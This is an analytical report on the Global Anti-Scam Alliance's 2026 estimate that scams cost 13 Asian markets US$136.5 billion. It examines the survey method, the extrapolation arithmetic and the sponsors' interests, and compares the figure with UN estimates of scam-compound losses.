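# The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's estimate that scams cost Asia US$136.5 billion in a year

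## What was announced in Bangkok, and who announced it

On 10 November 2026 the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a non-profit membership body of companies, public agencies and consumer groups, announced an estimate that people in 13 Asian markets had lost US$136.5 billion to scams in twelve months. A scam is a deception that leads a person to hand over money, or information that someone then uses to take money. A market is a country or territory that GASA surveys separately, such as Thailand or Hong Kong. GASA made the estimate by asking a sample of adults about their losses and scaling the answers up to whole populations, rather than by counting cases in police or bank records.

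GASA released the figure in Bangkok on 10 November, the first day of its two-day Global Anti-Scam Summit Asia 2026. It organised the summit with the Royal Thai Police, the Bank of Thailand and Thailand's Ministry of Digital Economy and Society, and more than 800 leaders from government and business took part, according to the Thai news site Post Today (2026). GASA also warned of growing threats from artificial intelligence, as Saiyasombut reported in *Estimated US$136.5b lost to scams, fraud across Asia in past year* (2026). CNA's *Scam losses across Asia estimated at US$136.5b in past year* (2026) opens with GASA's warning that governments and companies cannot tackle scams alone, since criminal syndicates operate across borders and use increasingly advanced technology to evade detection.

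Jeff Kuo presented the findings. He is chief executive and co-founder of Gogolook, which makes the caller-identification app Whoscall, and does not work for GASA. GASA also launched a Thai chapter at the summit. Post Today reported that Gogolook's managing director in Thailand, Kodchasorn Jaijam, set out the chapter's plans for joint projects between sectors, exchange of data on new types of scam, and public awareness campaigns.

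### The alliance and its members

GASA was operating by March 2022. That month, EURid, the registry for .eu web addresses, renewed an agreement with GASA and with ScamAdviser, which keeps a blacklist of malicious websites (EURid, 2022). EURid also applied to become an official member of GASA.

GASA describes scamming as a global, organised industry that exploits gaps between jurisdictions, and the response to it as fragmented. Prevention, policing and consumer protection often happen separately or stop at national borders. The alliance aims to connect these efforts, under the motto "It takes a network to beat a network". Its call for cooperation in Bangkok reflected this existing view rather than the survey's results, and it would presumably have made the same call if the estimated losses had been half as large.

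Jorij Abraham, GASA's managing director, worked in online retail before he worked on scams. He set up the Ecommerce Foundation in 2011 to promote digital trade and directed research for the Dutch and European e-commerce associations from 2013 to 2017, according to a biography at FF News, which also lists him as managing director of ScamAdviser.

The alliance has over 100 member organisations, which GASA's *Global Network* describes as banks and other financial firms, technology companies, government bodies, law enforcement agencies and consumer protection groups. Microsoft is a Foundation Member, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, became one in December 2025 (*OpenAI Joins the Global Anti-Scam Alliance as Foundation Member*, 2025). GASA has since worked with OpenAI on Scam.org, a site with an AI assistant that advises people in more than 50 languages (*Global Anti-Scam Alliance Launches Scam.org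 with OpenAI and Key Partners*). GASA, which warns about criminals using AI, is therefore also promoting AI as a defence, together with a company that sells it.

Companies help fund both the summits and the research. Gogolook, Meta, Google, Trend Micro, CUBE AI and Outseer sponsored the Bangkok meeting. Ticket sales also bring in income. GASA's *Asia's Leadership Against Scams* lists prices from US$150 for regulators, police and charities to US$750 for technology providers and professional firms. Online attendance was free.

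The alliance's best-known publications are its survey reports, most of them titled *State of Scams*. The global edition of October 2025 surveyed 46,000 adults in 42 markets, according to GASA's *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025). GASA also publishes national editions and regional ones, such as the survey of 6,000 adults in South-east Asia that it announced in *New Study Reveals 63% of Southeast Asians Experienced Scams in Past Year*. Few outsiders read the full reports, which GASA keeps for members; people who register get a free version, as the entry for GASA's *State of Scams in Taiwan* (2026) explains. The public knows the 2026 Asian report mainly from a short summary by GASA and journalists' reports from Bangkok.

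### The companies behind the reports

Companies with a commercial interest in scam prevention have helped produce this research for years. Gogolook and GASA presented their first Asia Scam Report together in 2023; in AAP's *GASA and Gogolook unveil first Asia Scam Report at Anti-Scam Asia Summit*, Kuo called his company one of GASA's founding members. *New GASA Report Estimates $688 Billion in Scam Losses Across Asia* (Rogers, 2024) stated that Mastercard and ScamAdviser sponsored the 2024 Asian report. Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, was the partner for the 2025 global report. BioCatch, another vendor, describes itself in *The State of Scams in Southeast Asia* as co-sponsor of that year's regional report. In 2026 GASA produced its report on Thailand with Mastercard and Whoscall, and it credits Mastercard and Gogolook with the same role in the Philippines.

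Some of these firms also have ties to one another. In September 2024, ScamAdviser (2024) announced that it was combining its database of web domains with Gogolook's tools in a product for businesses. The following month, GASA announced the Asian report that ScamAdviser had helped sponsor. Two years later, Gogolook's chief executive presented the 2026 edition in Bangkok.

A company that sells protection against scams benefits when the public believes that losses are very large, which is a good reason to examine how GASA reached its total. It is a much weaker reason to think the total is wrong. The simple explanation that sponsors push the number up also does not fit the history very well. The 2024 report, which had two commercial sponsors, put losses in 13 Asian markets at US$688 billion, about five times the 2026 figure.

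The large platforms and payment companies have a different interest, which is more relevant to remedies than to totals. Facebook was the platform that scammers used most to reach Thais, at 54%, with the messaging app LINE at 48%, according to the Thai business news site Bangkokbiznews (2026). Meta, which owns Facebook, sponsored the summit and had two people on its editorial board. Of the twelve board members GASA listed, ten came from Google, Meta, Amazon, Visa and Gogolook, one from GSMA, the trade body of mobile operators, and one from GASA itself. None came from a government or a consumer group, although Thai state agencies co-organised the event. A platform or card network stands to lose money under a rule that makes it repay victims, and risks far less by endorsing cooperation.

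### How a scam runs

Bangkokbiznews singled out impersonation, shopping and investment scams as common. In an impersonation scam, the criminal poses as someone the victim trusts or fears, such as a bank, the police or an employer. In a shopping scam, the victim pays for goods that never arrive. In an investment scam, the criminal offers high returns on a worthless or imaginary scheme, and may show the victim invented profits to get a second, larger payment.

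The most common type of scam varies by place and survey. GASA's 2025 global survey found that shopping scams had affected 54% of victims, while BioCatch found that investment scams were the type people in South-east Asia reported most that year. The most common type may not cause the largest losses, because a shopper whose shoes never arrive loses only the price of the shoes, while the victim of an investment scam may put in their savings.

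In a romance-baiting scam, weeks of friendly or romantic messages lead to a fake investment, often in cryptocurrency. A victim describing it in a survey could reasonably call it either an investment scam or a romance scam. Experts who sort scams by their psychology put call-centre scams, which rely on fear, in a separate class, according to The Star's *US$3.39bil lost to scams in Thailand in past year* (2025). Romance baiting works on a different emotion and can proceed slowly, while a caller who claims to be a police officer wants the victim to act before thinking.

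Most scams follow the same few steps, starting with contact. The telephone is still a main channel, at 56% across Asia and 72% in Thailand. According to Bangkokbiznews, this is because phone calls reach people who don't use social media, and the pressure of a live conversation leaves victims little time to check anything. Some callers now use AI to imitate the voice of someone the victim knows, such as a boss. Other scams begin with a text message or an advertisement.

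The criminal then often moves the conversation elsewhere. Kuo said that in Thailand, a fake advertisement on Facebook catches the victim's interest, and the scammer then invites the victim to chat on LINE or Messenger, where the scammer can build trust and continue the deception. This makes the scam harder to stop, because no single company sees all of it. Facebook has the advertisement, the messaging service has the chat, and the bank sees only a customer making a payment.

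This middle stage can be short. In its 2025 survey of South-east Asia, GASA found that two thirds of scams took place within 24 hours of the first contact. Romance-baiting is among the scams that take longer.

Bangkokbiznews reports that 49% of scam victims' payments in Thailand went by bank or other electronic transfer, compared with an average of 36% across Asia, and 29% went through digital wallets. Victims generally make these transfers themselves, unlike in theft by hacking. This makes most scams awkward for banks, because the instruction to pay comes from the account holder.

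Last, the criminal has to launder the money, which means moving it until nobody can easily trace it to the crime. A common method is to pass it through several bank accounts in other people's names, and then perhaps into cryptocurrency and abroad. Criminals do this quickly because a bank can freeze only what is still in the account. GASA reported that 22% of the South-east Asians in the 2025 survey who had lost money got back at least some of it.

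One dishonest seller can run a shopping scam alone, but longer and more elaborate schemes need people to find victims, talk to them and move the money. Scam syndicates provide those people. They are organised crime groups that run scams as a business, often across several countries. Cambodia and Myanmar have become a centre for syndicates that run fake-romance and cryptocurrency frauds, many of them from fortified compounds, according to The Straits Times' *Scam losses soar in Asia* (2026). Groups that once kept to one territory or one type of crime now combine online fraud with human trafficking and other trades, and share financial and operational infrastructure, according to Koroleva (2026), in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*.

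The discussion in Bangkok was mostly about syndicates, but GASA's total does not measure what syndicates earn. GASA based the total on the answers of people who lost money, and victims seldom know whether the scammer worked in a compound or alone.

### What is in dispute

There is little disagreement that scams do great harm in Asia, but the size of the losses is disputed. The United Nations put losses to transnational online scams at up to US$114.1 billion for 2025, using a different method and a different set of countries, and critics of survey totals doubt that a sample of adults can yield a reliable sum in the billions. Criminals clearly use AI, as the imitated voices show, but it is uncertain whether AI is adding to the losses or mostly replacing tools and workers that syndicates already had. People also disagree about whether the cross-border cooperation GASA calls for reduces losses,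 or whether it would be more effective to make banks, telecoms operators and platforms pay when they fail to stop a scam.

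## How a survey of 17,460 adults becomes US$136.5 billion

GASA surveys the public because people who lose money to scams often do not report it to the authorities, a problem known as under-reporting. Police totals leave out victims who stayed silent because they felt ashamed, did not know whom to call or saw no point in calling. A survey can reach these victims, so GASA considers it the only way to see the true scale of the losses.

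Its own results support the first part of that argument. In the 2026 survey, 9% of adults had lost money to a scam, while 4% had reported one to the authorities. Even if every report came from someone who had lost money, more than half of those who lost money did not report it. Malaysians who had not reported a scam gave mostly practical reasons, according to AsiaOne's *Scammed again and again* (2026): 48% were unsure whom to tell and 35% found the process complicated. Another 29% thought a report would make no difference, 27% feared that nobody would believe them and 25% felt ashamed.

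Banks ought to know about many of the scam losses that the police never see. In the online survey for GASA's *State of Scams in Southeast Asia* (2025), people in six countries who had experienced a scam said where they had reported it. Only 17% had gone to the police, and 18% had told nobody, not even family or friends. Among those who had lost money, 73% had told the bank or payment service that handled the payment.

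### The survey and its results

GASA surveyed 17,460 adults in 13 Asian markets. According to its public summary, 71% had encountered a scam in the past year, meaning that a scammer had approached them, whether or not they lost anything. Of those exposed, 62% interacted with a scammer. Of the whole sample, 9% lost money or gave away personal information that led to a loss. This 9% loss rate is the only one of these percentages used to estimate total losses. Bangkokbiznews reported that 51% of people who had lost money had fallen victim more than once within the year.

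The summary also says that 66% of adults felt confident of recognising a scam, and GASA sees a large gap between this confidence and people's behaviour. The two percentages can't establish that by themselves, because the confident people may not be the ones who interacted with scammers, and an interaction may be no more than a reply to a message. GASA's *Thailand Faces Unprecedented Scam Crisis with ₿115.3 Billion Lost Annually*, from the year before, has better evidence. In that survey, 66% of the Thais who felt confident had fallen for a scam, compared with 60% of all Thai adults, so confidence evidently didn't protect them.

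Asia's results are similar to those for the rest of the world. GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2026) covered 58,900 adults in 42 markets. Of these adults, 75% had encountered a scam, 35% had interacted with a scammer, 9% had lost money and 3% had reported a scam to the authorities. In GASA's 2025 survey, 23% of adults worldwide had lost money. Crime is unlikely to have fallen that far in a year, and a change in the questions would more easily explain the drop.

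### What GASA has and has not made public

The public summary leaves out details that matter for checking the total. It does not name the 13 markets or give the dates of the fieldwork. It also does not explain how GASA found its respondents, weighted their answers or treated extremely large losses.

GASA issued 2026 reports on Thailand, Malaysia, Taiwan, Hong Kong and the Philippines. The Star's *Malaysia leads region in scam reporting, fund recovery, says Global Anti-Scam Alliance* (2026) adds Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which GASA placed among the Asian markets with the highest losses per victim. If GASA drew all of these from the same survey, it covered at least eight markets. In Malaysia, the fieldwork ran from 16 March to 13 April 2026 and covered 1,930 people aged 18 and over, according to AsiaOne's *Confident but still caught* (2026). If the other markets kept to similar dates,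 the estimate covers roughly spring 2025 to spring 2026 and was already more than half a year old when GASA announced it in Bangkok.

The South-east Asian report of 2025 is the best guide to the method because it has full notes. The research agency Opinium ran that survey for GASA as a 15-minute online questionnaire in local languages. Respondents came from an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Opinium set quotas so that the sample resembled the adult population in age, gender and region, then weighted the answers, counting people from under-represented groups a little more heavily. It set no quota for education, and 60% of the respondents had a university degree. The notes mention no upper limit on the losses a respondent could enter and no rule for removing implausible ones.

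The wording of the questions determines what counts as a loss. In 2025 respondents gave the total they had lost to scams over twelve months, including any money they later recovered, so the answer is a gross loss. Because each person gave one sum for the whole year, someone who fell for three scams counted as one victim, and repeat victims did not inflate the total. The broad list of scams included identity theft, and one of the examples was a criminal using someone's credit card without consent, which can happen without deceiving the card's owner.

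A survey of adults also misses some losses. In Taiwan, 18% of parents said a child of theirs had been scammed, according to *兩大管道成詐騙新主力！詐騙受害者「二次傷害」* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網. The total includes those losses only if the parents counted them as their own. It presumably also excludes companies' fraud losses, since the questions are about the respondent's own losses.

### From answers to a total

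To scale its answers up to a whole population, a step called extrapolation, GASA needs three numbers for each market:

losses in a market = number of adults × loss rate × mean loss

The mean loss is all the money that respondents lost, divided by the number who lost any. Multiplying the first two numbers gives an estimate of how many victims there are in each market, and multiplying that by the mean loss gives an estimate of how much they lost. The regional total is the sum for the 13 markets.

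We can check this for Malaysia because GASA published two totals for it. AsiaOne quotes a loss of RM2.72 billion based on the median loss of RM738 per victim (the middle value when losses are ranked by size), and RM19.7 billion based on the mean of RM5,359.10. Dividing each total by the matching loss per victim gives about 3.7 million victims, so GASA evidently multiplied the same number of victims by two different averages. At Malaysia's loss rate of 14%, that implies an adult population of about 26 million.

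The larger Malaysian total is more than seven times the smaller one, though both come from the same answers. Only the mean, multiplied by the number of victims, can give a true total. If four people lose $100 each and a fifth loses $10,000, they lose $10,400 together. Five times the mean of $2,080 gives that total, while five times the median of $100 gives $500. The median reflects a typical victim's loss well, but a total based on it leaves out most of the money. The mean, however, depends heavily on a few large losses, which are rare in a sample. GASA was right to publish both numbers for Malaysia, and doing the same for the regional total would help readers.

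### Thailand as a worked example

GASA put Thai losses at 65.86 billion baht, or US$1.85 billion, and the mean loss at 11,951.20 baht. Dividing the total by the mean gives about 5.5 million victims. EconoTimes' *GASA Survey Estimates Thailand Scam Losses at About $1.85 Billion* (2026) reported a loss rate of 10% in Thailand, so GASA must have assumed about 55 million adults. Because the loss rate is rounded, the number could be anywhere from 52 to 58 million. An adult population of 55 million is reasonable for a country with around 66 million people and few children.

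GASA questioned 1,290 Thais, and 10% of them, or about 129 people, reported losing money. At the mean loss, they lost some 1.5 million baht in total, which is a little over US$43,000. Each respondent represented nearly 43,000 adults, and multiplying 1.5 million baht by that number gives 65.86 billion baht. All surveys scale up in this way, and it is a legitimate method, but the Thai estimate is still based on what about 129 people remembered losing, and the whole US$136.5 billion is based on the answers of roughly 1,570 people.

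The estimate for the year before is harder to reconcile with Thailand's population. In 2025 GASA reported Thai losses of 115.3 billion baht, with a loss rate of 14% and a mean loss of 12,955.60 baht. Those figures imply 8.9 million victims and about 64 million adults, which is nearly everyone in Thailand, including children. Rounding doesn't explain this, because even a loss rate of 14.5% would imply 61 million adults. GASA most likely multiplied by something close to the total population in 2025 and by the adult population in 2026.

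The Thai total fell by 43% between the two surveys. Most of the fall came from a lower loss rate, and a little came from a slightly smaller mean loss. The rest came from a drop of about 13% in the implied number of adults, which doesn't reflect a real change in scams.

The Philippine figures do agree with each other. Nuval (2026) reports in *More Filipinos encounter scams in 2026* that Filipinos lost 121.8 billion pesos, a mean of 10,427 pesos per victim, which implies 11.7 million victims. Nuval says 15% of people who had encountered a scam lost money, but the figures fit better if the 15% refers to all adults. That implies 78 million adults, which is plausible. If the 15% covers only people who had encountered a scam, the country would need about 93 million adults, too many for a young population of some 115 million.

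### The mean loss across Asia

GASA's public summary gives no mean loss per victim for the region. The mean is US$136.5 billion divided by the number of victims, which depends on how many adults live in the 13 markets, and five of those markets remain unidentified. If the markets have a billion adults in total, a loss rate of 9% gives 90 million victims and a mean loss of about US$1,500. With 600 million adults, the mean rises to about US$2,500, and with 2.5 billion it falls to about US$600. China and India have roughly a billion adults each, so the mean depends mainly on whether GASA surveyed them.

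Even with a full list, this would be a rough calculation, because GASA appears to average across markets without weighting them by population. Its 2025 report on South-east Asia gives a regional mean loss of US$660, which is the simple average of six national means ranging from US$114.80 in Indonesia to US$2,132.10 in Singapore. Singapore, with a few million adults, therefore had the same influence on the average as Indonesia, which has around 200 million. The regional loss rate of 22% is also the simple average of the six national rates.

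Averages of this kind don't work in the formula. GASA estimated the losses in those six countries at US$23.6 billion. With a mean loss of US$660 and a loss rate of 22%, that total implies only about 163 million adults, fewer than Indonesia alone has. The total can still be sound if GASA calculated it market by market. But if GASA averaged the same way in 2026, 9% is the loss rate of a typical market and may differ from the share of all adults in the region who lost money.

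Whichever population is right, the regional mean loss is well above Thailand's mean of about US$336. That agrees with the list in The Star, where Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Malaysia are among the markets with the largest losses per victim. Most of these markets are wealthy, so people there tend to have more savings to lose.

Thailand, Malaysia and the Philippines, the markets with published totals, together account for less than US$10 billion at recent exchange rates, so more than nine tenths of the US$136.5 billion must come from the other ten markets. A large error in the Thai survey would hardly change the regional total, but an error of the same proportion in Japan, or in China if GASA included it, could change it by many billions of dollars.

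### How the markets compare

The national results differ most in the loss rate, which was twice as high in Malaysia as in Taiwan.

| | Adults surveyed | Encountered a scam | Interacted, of those exposed | Lost money | Victims more than once, of those who lost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Asian markets | 17,460 | 71% | 62% | 9% | 51% |
| Thailand | 1,290 | 79% | 58% | 10% | 60% |
| Malaysia | 1,930 | 83% | 70% | 14% | 53% |
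| Taiwan | 1,240 | 75% | 52% | 7% | 45% |

More than 80% of respondents in Hong Kong had encountered a scam, according to the headline of GASA's report on the territory. Scammers therefore approach most adults in all four places, and how often people encounter scams is a poor guide to how often they lose money. Thais and Taiwanese encountered scams at similar rates, but Thais were more likely to lose money.

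The Taiwanese results show why these percentages shouldn't be multiplied together. GASA reports that 30% of Taiwanese adults interacted with a scammer, and that 52% of those exposed to a scam did. But 75% of adults encountered a scam, and 52% of 75% is 39%, not 30%. GASA must have used a narrower group for the second percentage than for the first, perhaps people who had encountered one of the scams on its list. The estimate of losses doesn't depend on the interaction rate, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the total.

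### Contact and payment

Phone calls remain the most common way for scammers to reach people in Asia (Saiyasombut, 2026). In Malaysia, phone calls stood at 69%, nearly as high as in Thailand, followed by WhatsApp at 67% and Telegram at 40%, according to AsiaOne. Calls and text messages were also the most common channels in Hong Kong. Filipinos encountered scams mainly through text messages, at 68%.

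In Taiwan, by contrast, scammers are shifting quickly to email, social media and messaging apps, and investment scams are the most common type, according to *台灣詐騙猖狂！45%受害者「不只受騙一次」 2平台超過4成有詐* (2026) from the Taiwanese technology site udn科技玩家. 黃 (2026) reported in *台灣詐騙調查* that most encounters took place on LINE, Facebook and similar platforms.

These percentages measure how many people encountered scammers through each channel, not how much they lost through it. One person can encounter scammers through several channels. Thousands of unconvincing text messages may cause smaller losses than a few long conversations.

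Payment habits vary at least as much. Thai victims rely on bank transfers more than the Asian average. In GASA's 2025 survey, among people who had lost money, 73% of Thais had paid by bank transfer, while 74% of Filipinos had used a digital wallet and only 14% a bank transfer. Singaporeans spread their payments more widely, with 36% using bank transfers and 26% credit cards. Banks that delay suspicious transfers could therefore stop many scam payments in Thailand, but in the Philippines wallet companies would have to stop most of them.

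## The United Nations estimate of losses to organised crime

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) treats scam losses as the takings of an organised industry, whereas GASA adds up what individual victims say they lost. On 21 July 2026, UNODC estimated 2025 losses in East Asia, South-east Asia, Australia and New Zealand at US$88.3 billion to US$114.1 billion. Its estimate for 2023 was US$18 billion to US$37 billion.

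The new range comes from *An Interconnected Criminal Ecosystem*, a UNODC assessment that also covers drugs, illegal gambling and firearms. Koroleva reported that the assessment valued South-east Asia's methamphetamine, ketamine and heroin markets at US$75 billion to US$109.7 billion a year. Scams would therefore be similar in size to the region's drug trade, though the comparison is loose because the drug range measures sales, while the scam range measures victims' losses over a wider area.

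### How UNODC arrived at its figures

UNODC explained its method for 2023 in a footnote to *Transnational Organized Crime and the Convergence of Cyber-Enabled Fraud, Underground Banking* (2024). For each country it used this formula:

estimated loss = reported loss × (100 ÷ reporting rate in per cent)

The reported loss is the amount that appears in official records, and the reporting rate is an estimate of how much of the problem reaches those records. If victims reported losing US$1 billion and the reporting rate was 20%, the estimated loss would be US$5 billion. UNODC made this calculation for 12 countries and territories and added up the results. The 12 were China, Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam.

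UNODC starts from official records, but it also needs a reporting rate, which has to come from a survey or from someone's judgement.

The choice of reporting rate greatly affects the estimated total. GASA's 2026 Asian survey implies a rate of at most about 44%, while its 2025 survey of South-east Asia gave a rate of 17% for reporting to the police. UNODC's formula would multiply reported losses by about 2.3 at the higher rate and by 5.9 at the lower one, so the same police records could produce one total more than twice the other.

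If the reporting rate is a share of victims rather than of money, the formula also depends on unreported losses being as large, on average, as reported ones. People who lose a lot have more reason to go to the police, so the formula would tend to overstate the total. Shame may keep some victims of long romance-baiting scams from telling anyone about large losses, but this seems unlikely to cancel the effect of all the small losses that people don't bother to report.

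The formula for 2025 is less certain, because Reuters and the news agency AFP reported the new range without explaining how UNODC calculated it. The top of the 2023 range is about twice the bottom, while the top of the 2025 range is only 29% above the bottom, which suggests that something changed. Official records normally give a single sum, so most of the spread in the 2023 range probably came from doubt about reporting rates. UNODC may have since found better evidence on those rates or changed its method.

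In 2024 UNODC also made an estimate that fits its view of scamming as an industry much better. It multiplied the estimated number of workers in scam centres in ten South-east Asian countries by the average amount each brought in, using information from the region's law enforcement agencies. The result was US$27.4 billion to US$36.5 billion a year. UNODC acknowledged that both the number of workers and the average takings were uncertain.

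This range lies within the estimate of victims' losses for 2023 but doesn't confirm it, because the calculation from the workforce covers money taken by centres in South-east Asia from victims anywhere in the world, while the calculation from reported losses covers money lost by victims in 12 places, whoever took it. An Associated Press story carried by Fortune in April 2025 confusingly described UNODC's estimate of just under US$40 billion a year as the centres' "profits". If that figure came from the same kind of calculation, it refers to takings before the syndicates paid for buildings, guards, recruiters and launderers.

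### Whose losses the UN figure covers

Press accounts differ on who lost the US$88.3 billion to US$114.1 billion. In *Crime gangs snare more than $88 billion in scams in Asia-Pacific*, McPherson (2026) reported for Reuters that gangs had defrauded residents of the Asia-Pacific region. The Straits Times, which carried AFP's report, also described the victims as people in the named regions. The German broadcaster DW gave the same range as losses "globally". Another DW article reported that the International Organization for Migration had cited UNODC for US$114 billion in losses caused by scam centres. This omits the lower end of the range and attributes all the losses to the centres.

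The Reuters and AFP reading is almost certainly right. UNODC (2024) described its 2023 figure as losses from scams "targeting victims in East and Southeast Asia", and its formula started from the losses reported in each place. The list of territories for 2025 also makes sense only as a list of where victims live, because it includes New Zealand, which is not known as a centre of the scam industry. According to The Straits Times, UNODC also said that China, South Korea and Taiwan had reported the largest losses in the previous two years.

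The UN range therefore doesn't measure the syndicates' income. It leaves out the large sums they take from Americans, Europeans and Indians. US authorities reported billions of dollars in losses to cryptocurrency and romance-baiting scams in 2023 alone, according to The Star's *UN sounds alarm on scam expansion* (2025). The range probably also includes money that went to people with no connection to a syndicate. UNODC attributed a high proportion, but not all, of the 2023 losses to organised groups in South-east Asia. AFP called the 2025 losses "transnational", but domestic scams would be hard to remove from the records because police often don't know where a scammer was.

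### Whether losses tripled

AFP reported that losses had at least tripled since 2023, but the estimated ranges allow for a smaller increase. The top of the 2025 range is 3.1 times the top of the 2023 range, and the bottom is 4.9 times the earlier bottom. But if the true figure was near the top of the range in 2023 and near the bottom in 2025, losses grew about 2.4 times.

The two ranges also cover different places. The 2025 range includes Australia and New Zealand, which were not among UNODC's 12 countries and territories for 2023. If people in those two countries lost more than US$3.1 billion in 2025, the upper estimate for the original area less than tripled. But adding the two countries can't explain most of the increase. People there would have had to lose US$51.3 billion, or more than US$1,500 per person, to account for the gap between the high estimate for 2023 and the low estimate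 for 2025.

A change in the reporting rate could explain much more. Suppose UNODC assumed a rate of 20% for a country in 2023 and 10% in 2025. Its estimate would double even if victims reported the same losses. The estimate would also rise too fast if publicity persuaded more victims to come forward and UNODC kept the old rate, because it would then treat the extra reports as extra losses.

The size of the workforce offers a rough check. The UN's crime research institute, UNICRI (2026), put the number of people in the industry at 300,000 or more. If 300,000 workers had taken all the losses in the 2025 range, each would have brought in between US$294,000 and US$380,000 in a year. Dividing UNODC's 2024 estimate of the industry's takings among the same number of people gives US$91,000 to US$122,000 each. Either the industry had far more than 300,000 workers, or each worker took about three times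 as much as before, or a large part of the losses went to other criminals. This doesn't disprove the higher total, because 300,000 is a minimum and AI may have made workers more productive, but it shows how much would have had to change in a short time.

Losses in the region probably rose steeply between 2023 and 2025. Even the smallest increase consistent with UNODC's two ranges is more than a doubling, and the added countries are too small to account for that. Losses may have tripled, but the ranges aren't enough to confirm it.

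### Compounds, trafficked workers and shared services

UNODC has stronger evidence of how the industry works than of how much money it takes. For its 2024 report, UNODC studied indictments, court documents and company records, consulted police forces, and mapped thousands of Telegram groups and channels. Security companies supplied data and analysis. One of them, Trend Micro, later sponsored GASA's summit in Bangkok.

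Much of the scamming takes place in scam compounds, where large numbers of people work. UNODC described high walls, barbed wire, armed guards and strict surveillance of the workers. Satellite images show that KK Park in Myanmar's Kayin State, one of the best-known compounds, grew rapidly between 2019 and 2024. Others use casinos, hotels or technology parks as fronts. Monitors cited by DW said Myanmar's civil war has made it easier for scammers to set up there. In Cambodia, the main centres are Poipet, on the Thai border, and the coastal city of Sihanoukville, according to JURIST's *UN report exposes explosive growth of Southeast Asian crime syndicates* (2026).

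The owner of a scam compound typically rents space to criminal groups, and one site may have many tenants, who run different schemes aimed at different countries. UNODC regards Chinese syndicates as the main organisers. These syndicates first targeted mostly Chinese speakers and later looked for victims worldwide.

Some of the workers came willingly, while others are victims of trafficking. Recruiters commonly lure the victims with false job advertisements, and the syndicate then forces them to defraud strangers. UNODC calls this trafficking for forced criminality. Police may find willing workers and trafficking victims in the same room, which complicates their work. By July 2026, investigators had identified people from at least 80 countries and territories in the region's compounds. That figure shows how widely the syndicates recruit, but gives little indication of how many workers came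 from each place or how many were forced to be there.

Recruitment networks move people through transit hubs in Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Advertisements linked to the industry have sought speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Spanish, Italian, French, Swedish, Norwegian and English. Syndicates presumably want Polish speakers because they plan to defraud Poles, whose losses would not appear in the UN estimate. As the industry moves into Europe, its income can grow without raising the losses that UNODC counts in Asia.

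Few criminal groups need to do everything themselves, because specialists sell them stolen personal data, malicious software, workers and money-laundering services. Much of this trade takes place on Telegram. Delphine Schantz, UNODC's representative for South-east Asia and the Pacific, compared the arrangement to "corporate franchising", with specialised departments that serve the whole network. A new group can start quickly because it can buy what it lacks. If the police close one group down, its suppliers still have other customers.

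Laundering is the most important of these services, because a syndicate has little use for stolen money until it can spend it safely. The region already had poorly regulated casinos, illegal gambling sites and underground banks that moved money for them. Gambling hides laundering well because large sums change hands constantly and the authorities struggle to trace where a gambler's money came from. Many of these businesses now use cryptocurrency, and some have become unlicensed exchanges. UN News (2026) described fraud as only the surface of a system of corruption, trafficking and laundering, so Schantz called for financial investigations that reach the people at the top.

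The industry has also spread. In April 2025, Benedikt Hofmann, then UNODC's acting regional representative, said in Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals* that the syndicates were spreading to find new places to do business as they grew and to hedge against the risk of further disruption in South-east Asia. By then, investigators had found Asian-led centres in Africa, South Asia, the Middle East and some Pacific islands. McPherson's July 2026 report adds that gangs had moved to East Timor, and UNODC described them as "jurisdiction shopping" for countries with weak regulation. Some operators switched to Starlink satellite internet after moving to remote sites without a connection or after a government cut an illegal cross-border one.

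### Why the UN and GASA totals do not confirm each other

GASA's US$136.5 billion is about 20% above the top of the UN range and 55% above the bottom. That is close for estimates of a hidden crime, but other differences between the two estimates make it unsafe to conclude that independent methods have found roughly the same answer.

| | UNODC | GASA |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | US$88.3–114.1 billion | US$136.5 billion |
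| Territory | East Asia, South-east Asia, Australia and New Zealand | 13 Asian markets, not all of them identified |
| Period | 2025 | Twelve months, probably to spring 2026 |
| Kinds of scam | Online scams, mostly investment fraud | All scams that adults recalled, including shopping scams and telephone fraud |
| Method | In 2023, reported losses scaled up for under-reporting | Survey answers scaled up to the adult population |

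The difference in territory matters most, because India and Pakistan lie outside the UN's area but GASA may have surveyed one or both. GASA surveyed 13 markets and UNODC's list for 2023 had 12, so at least one of GASA's markets must be missing from that list. If, hypothetically, India and Pakistan accounted for US$40 billion of GASA's total, the remaining US$96.5 billion would fall inside the UN range. If they accounted for US$80 billion, the remaining US$56.5 billion would be far below the UN's lowest figure. The two totals could therefore be similar even if the estimates for the places they both cover were far apart.

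The UN's list for 2023 included China, which reported some of the largest losses. If GASA did not survey China, its total was higher than UNODC's even though it left out one of the largest contributors to UNODC's figure, and the two estimates would contradict each other.

The UN and GASA estimates cover only some of the same kinds of scam. Investment fraud makes up most of the UN estimate, while GASA's total covers a much wider range. This difference may be smaller than it appears, because Chinese prosecutors put telephone and online fraud into a single category, "telecommunications network fraud", so the UN total may include many telephone scams. Official records can also include losses by companies, which GASA presumably leaves out because it surveys individuals. The difference in period matters less, since the two estimates probably overlap by about nine months.

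The best reason for caution is how the two estimates have changed. GASA's 2024 total of US$688 billion was at least 18 times UNODC's estimate for 2023. Since then, UNODC's estimate has roughly tripled and GASA's has fallen by 80%, which is why they are close in 2026. If both organisations had been measuring the same losses reliably, their estimates would have moved in the same direction. Nothing in either method suggests that the estimates will stay close.

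Comparing the estimates country by country would be a much better test. Taiwan and South Korea would be good places to start, since both organisations cover them and UNODC lists them among the places with the largest reported losses. If the two methods gave similar totals there for the same year and the same kinds of scam, that would be good evidence for both methods.

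## Why survey totals may mislead

Estimates like GASA's had critics long before the Bangkok summit. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued that most published estimates of losses to online crime scaled up a handful of people's answers to a whole country. They concluded that nobody should trust these estimates at all.

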